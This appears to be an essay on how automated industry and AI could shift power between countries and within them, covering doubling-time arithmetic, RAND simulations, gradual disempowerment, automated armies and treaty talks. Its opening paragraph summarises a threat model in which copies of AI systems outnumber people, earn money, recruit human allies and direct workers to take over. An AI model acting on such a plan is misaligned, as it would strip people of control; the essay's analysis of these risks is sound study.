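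In the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. He estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn money and recruit human allies. Cotra also accepts that AI could take over while it still relied on people for important physical work. Even Lee thinks that AI could in theory run a society of willing people, using cameras and earpieces to direct them, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do.

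The number of robots in use is therefore a poor safety threshold. A government that waited for millions of humanoids before worrying about control might wait too long. Robots would still change what happened after a takeover, because an AI with a self-sufficient industry would not need human workers. Without such an industry, it would have to keep many people alive, fed and informed enough to do their jobs, which would give them chances to resist.

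### What a two-year lead is worth

Automated industry could also give one country power over others. The case for this is:

1. Military strength depends largely on industrial capacity.
2. A fully automated economy could double its output every year.
3. A country that automated two years before an equal rival would therefore have four times its rival's output.
4. That could be enough to dominate the rival.

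Binder adds that such a country would need no workers to make its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with an automated industry could have more firepower than one with far more people but no such industry.

The fourfold lead depends heavily on the doubling time. If both countries start with equal output and only the leader grows for the first two years, its lead is a factor of 2^(2/d), where d is the doubling time in years. The table applies this formula to Binder's estimates.

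| Doubling time | What it assumes | Leader's output compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Binder's round figure for a fully automated economy | 4 times |
| 1.5 years | Today's working hours and construction delays | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | The same, with people consuming about half of net output | 1.6 times |
| 4 years | Electricity production in the first years of the build-out | 1.4 times |

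The size of a country's lead also depends on how much manufacturing capacity it starts with. China already manufactures more than the United States. If the slower country began with twice the leader's capacity, a fourfold gain would make the leader only twice as large as its rival.

Once both countries double every year, the ratio between them stays the same. It widens only if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a case that Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His equation is:

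Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. By the time the smaller economy has grown by two thirds, the larger one produces six times as much as the smaller.

### Shared supply chains and early responses

Davidson also sets out the main objections. Because countries trade, the larger group of trading partners grows faster, rather than the larger country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. No country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade cutting everyone's output to a third, though he thinks a country might accept a brief loss to gain lasting dominance.

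Davidson finds it more convincing that rivals would copy the leader. They could take apart any robot they managed to buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build robots, and those robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips.

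Rivals could also act before a lead becomes overwhelming. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), modelled two economic blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In about half of 4,000 simulations, the leader's income was at least 100 times its rival's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the blocs tended to return to parity.

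These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the wide ranges from which Sytsma randomly drew the strength of each effect. For AI quality, more than 60% of the range consisted of values at which a lead would reinforce itself, and almost all the hundredfold leads came from runs with those values. Only 80 of the 4,000 simulations produced a hundredfold lead mainly through reinvestment in hardware, the route closest to an industrial explosion.

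Leads built on reinvestment were also easier to stop. Sytsma tested a case in which the rival waited until it was five times poorer than the leader and then restricted the leader's access to chips and other hardware. Moderate restrictions prevented 68% of the hundredfold leads when AI progress did not speed up further AI progress, but only 6% when it did. The rival might therefore have time to respond to a fourfold lead that came from automated industry alone.

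The simulations leave out alliances and war, and a country that expected to fall permanently behind might attack first. A country with a quarter of its rival's output can still destroy its rival's cities with nuclear weapons. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether twice a rival's output could amount to 30 years of technological advantage and military dominance. Against a nuclear power, the leader would probably also need a reliable missile defence, which decades of effort have not produced. Binder's arithmetic makes a strong case that early automation would bring great influence, but a much weaker case that it would bring control of the world.

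### Would authoritarian states build faster?

Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build highly capable AI but win the industrial race that follows. One reason they might is that they can hold consumption down. At the doubling times in the table, a country that reinvested everything could start two years after an equal rival that consumed half its net output and still catch up within two more years. China already invests about 40% of its output, roughly twice the American share. An authoritarian government can also build power lines and factories more easily despite local opposition.

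China's record gives this some support. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) notes that Chinese companies compete strongly or dominate in electric cars, clean energy, commercial drones and high-speed rail. The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes officials who chase crude targets such as patent counts, and a system in which loyalty increasingly matters more than competence. State-owned companies lag, while the most innovative companies, such as the AI developer DeepSeek, tend to lack strong political connections.

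Weak innovation would hold authoritarian states back less in an industrial explosion, because it needs no new science to begin. Bad planning would matter more. Binder's build-out assumes a planner who never builds the wrong factory, but officials who are rewarded for patent counts may build many wrong ones. Democracies can also hold consumption down when they feel threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War. The authoritarian advantage is therefore probably greatest in peacetime, before voters in democracies see a reason to consume less.

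### Governments that don't need their citizens

Automation could shift power within countries too:

1. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. This need helped citizens win political rights and keep them.
3. Automated industries and armies would remove it.
4. Therefore governments would answer less to their citizens.

The second premise has reasonable historical support. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why people in power agreed to share it. Rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they also offered political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Industrialisation made employers want educated workers, who could then demand more. He found less evidence that rulers gave way because they feared an armed population. He also cautions that modern democracy is young, so there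 are few cases to study and many other possible causes.

Binder compares an automated country to one that lives on oil, whose rulers can ignore their people because their money comes from wells. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens. Those citizens lack political power more than money, and people in an automated country could likewise be comfortable but have little say.

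Researchers disagree about how much oil is to blame for authoritarian rule. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing oil income had not generally made them less democratic. Many oil states were authoritarian before they found oil.

People could lose political power without any ruler planning it, through steps that each look sensible to the people who take them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people taking part. As AI replaces workers, officials and artists, each of these systems could drift away from what people want, and drift in one could speed up drift in the others. For example, a company that earns most of its money from AI might lobby for laws that favour AI, and a government that taxes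 the company might agree.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The concern is fair, because a country in political turmoil might not keep its chip factories running. But it becomes weaker as machines take over the factories, because production would then depend less on a functioning society.

Automated armies may be the more immediate danger, because human soldiers can refuse orders. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, covers military robots that outperform human soldiers as one way a small group could seize power. Such a group would need to control the robots' software, but it would not need the loyalty of thousands of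 soldiers.

### Can people secure their rights in advance?

A country can settle ownership, voting rights and limits on the military before its government stops needing workers. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found its first big oil field in 1969. It put much of the oil income into a public fund and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Citizens of an automated country could similarly own shares in its industry, and the law could require several independent officials to authorise any use of military robots.

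David Duvenaud, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership gives lasting protection. He told Wiblin in an interview that England's aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings once held absolute power and became figureheads. These examples show that formal rights can lose their value, although many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, an outcome most people would consider good.

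Norway isn't a full test either, because its government still needs workers, taxpayers and conscripts. No country has yet shown that democratic rights survive when the government needs almost nobody. The reply is therefore most useful as advice about when to act, since citizens can bargain more effectively for shares and legal limits while they can still go on strike.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as unlikely but very serious, which seems reasonable. *AGI Governments and Free Societies* warns that governments might also become too weak, losing authority to companies and other groups with powerful AI. Citizens could then still have the vote but gain less by using it.

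### Thirteen years of talks about weapons

All these replies depend on institutions acting in time. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, are a discouraging precedent. Members of the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss these weapons in November 2013, but did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026.

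Countries at UN talks on killer robots gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks take place under a convention that works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. An economy that doubled every year would quadruple during the two years allowed for negotiations.

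The delay arose mainly because governments disagreed about whether they wanted rules, and AI that drafted treaties in seconds would not have changed that. When governments agree, they can move quickly. After the same convention produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a ban outside it, and they signed one 14 months later. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's European neighbours have recently left because they feel threatened. A fast treaty among willing countries may therefore leave out those whose automated armies matter most.

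In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. They have more time to respond to changes in physical industry than in software, because a new factory usually takes at least a year to build and needs permits that officials can refuse.

### Slowing or steering the build-out

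Few existing proposals cover automated industry as a whole. Most concern one occupation, one kind of machine or one scarce part:

- **Unions:** American dockworkers demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries when they went on strike in 2024. They didn't get it, but they did win protections against fully automated equipment, according to Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*.
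- **Legislators:** Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks in the United States, to protect drivers' jobs.
- **Tax reformers:** *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It wants legislators to pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.
- **Governments with control of chips:** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Davidson discusses extending such controls to slow down rivals, which would change who builds first but wouldn't necessarily slow the leader.
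- **Researchers:** Cotra wants someone to map how many people each part of AI's supply chain needs and track how the number changes. This wouldn't slow anything, but it could warn governments that people were losing their hold.

Binder doubts that bans would last, including those set by international agreement, because places without bans would become so rich. Even if the United States and China both agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the machines.

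His objection is strongest against a ban by a single country. An international limit would need a way to detect cheating, which is easier in physical industry because satellites can spot a new steelworks or power station. But satellite images can't show whether people work inside, so inspectors would also need access to the site or to records of its staff and machines.

Inspectors could concentrate on parts that few companies can make, such as the most advanced chips. General-purpose robots need capable chips, but controls would work less well if older ones turned out to be good enough for most factory work. Similarly, officials could meter large data centres fairly easily for a token tax, but taxing a robot that runs a small model on its own chip would be much harder.

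Countries would also need a reason to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted members' trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, so most were better off joining. A similar agreement could deny chips and robot parts to countries that exceed a limit. It would need the support of both the United States and China, because either could supply much of what the other withheld.

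A narrower rule might be easier to uphold. If the number of essential workers matters as much as Cotra thinks, governments could require power stations and chip factories to keep enough trained people to run them by hand. These workers would cost little compared with the value of what the plants produce, so countries would gain less by cheating than under a broader rule. But the rule would preserve people's control over AI only if robots couldn't take over when the staff walked out.

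The dockworkers could enforce their demands because ports still needed them. At a fully automated port, the cranes would keep working through a strike, so a union would have to rely on courts and legislators to enforce the same contract.
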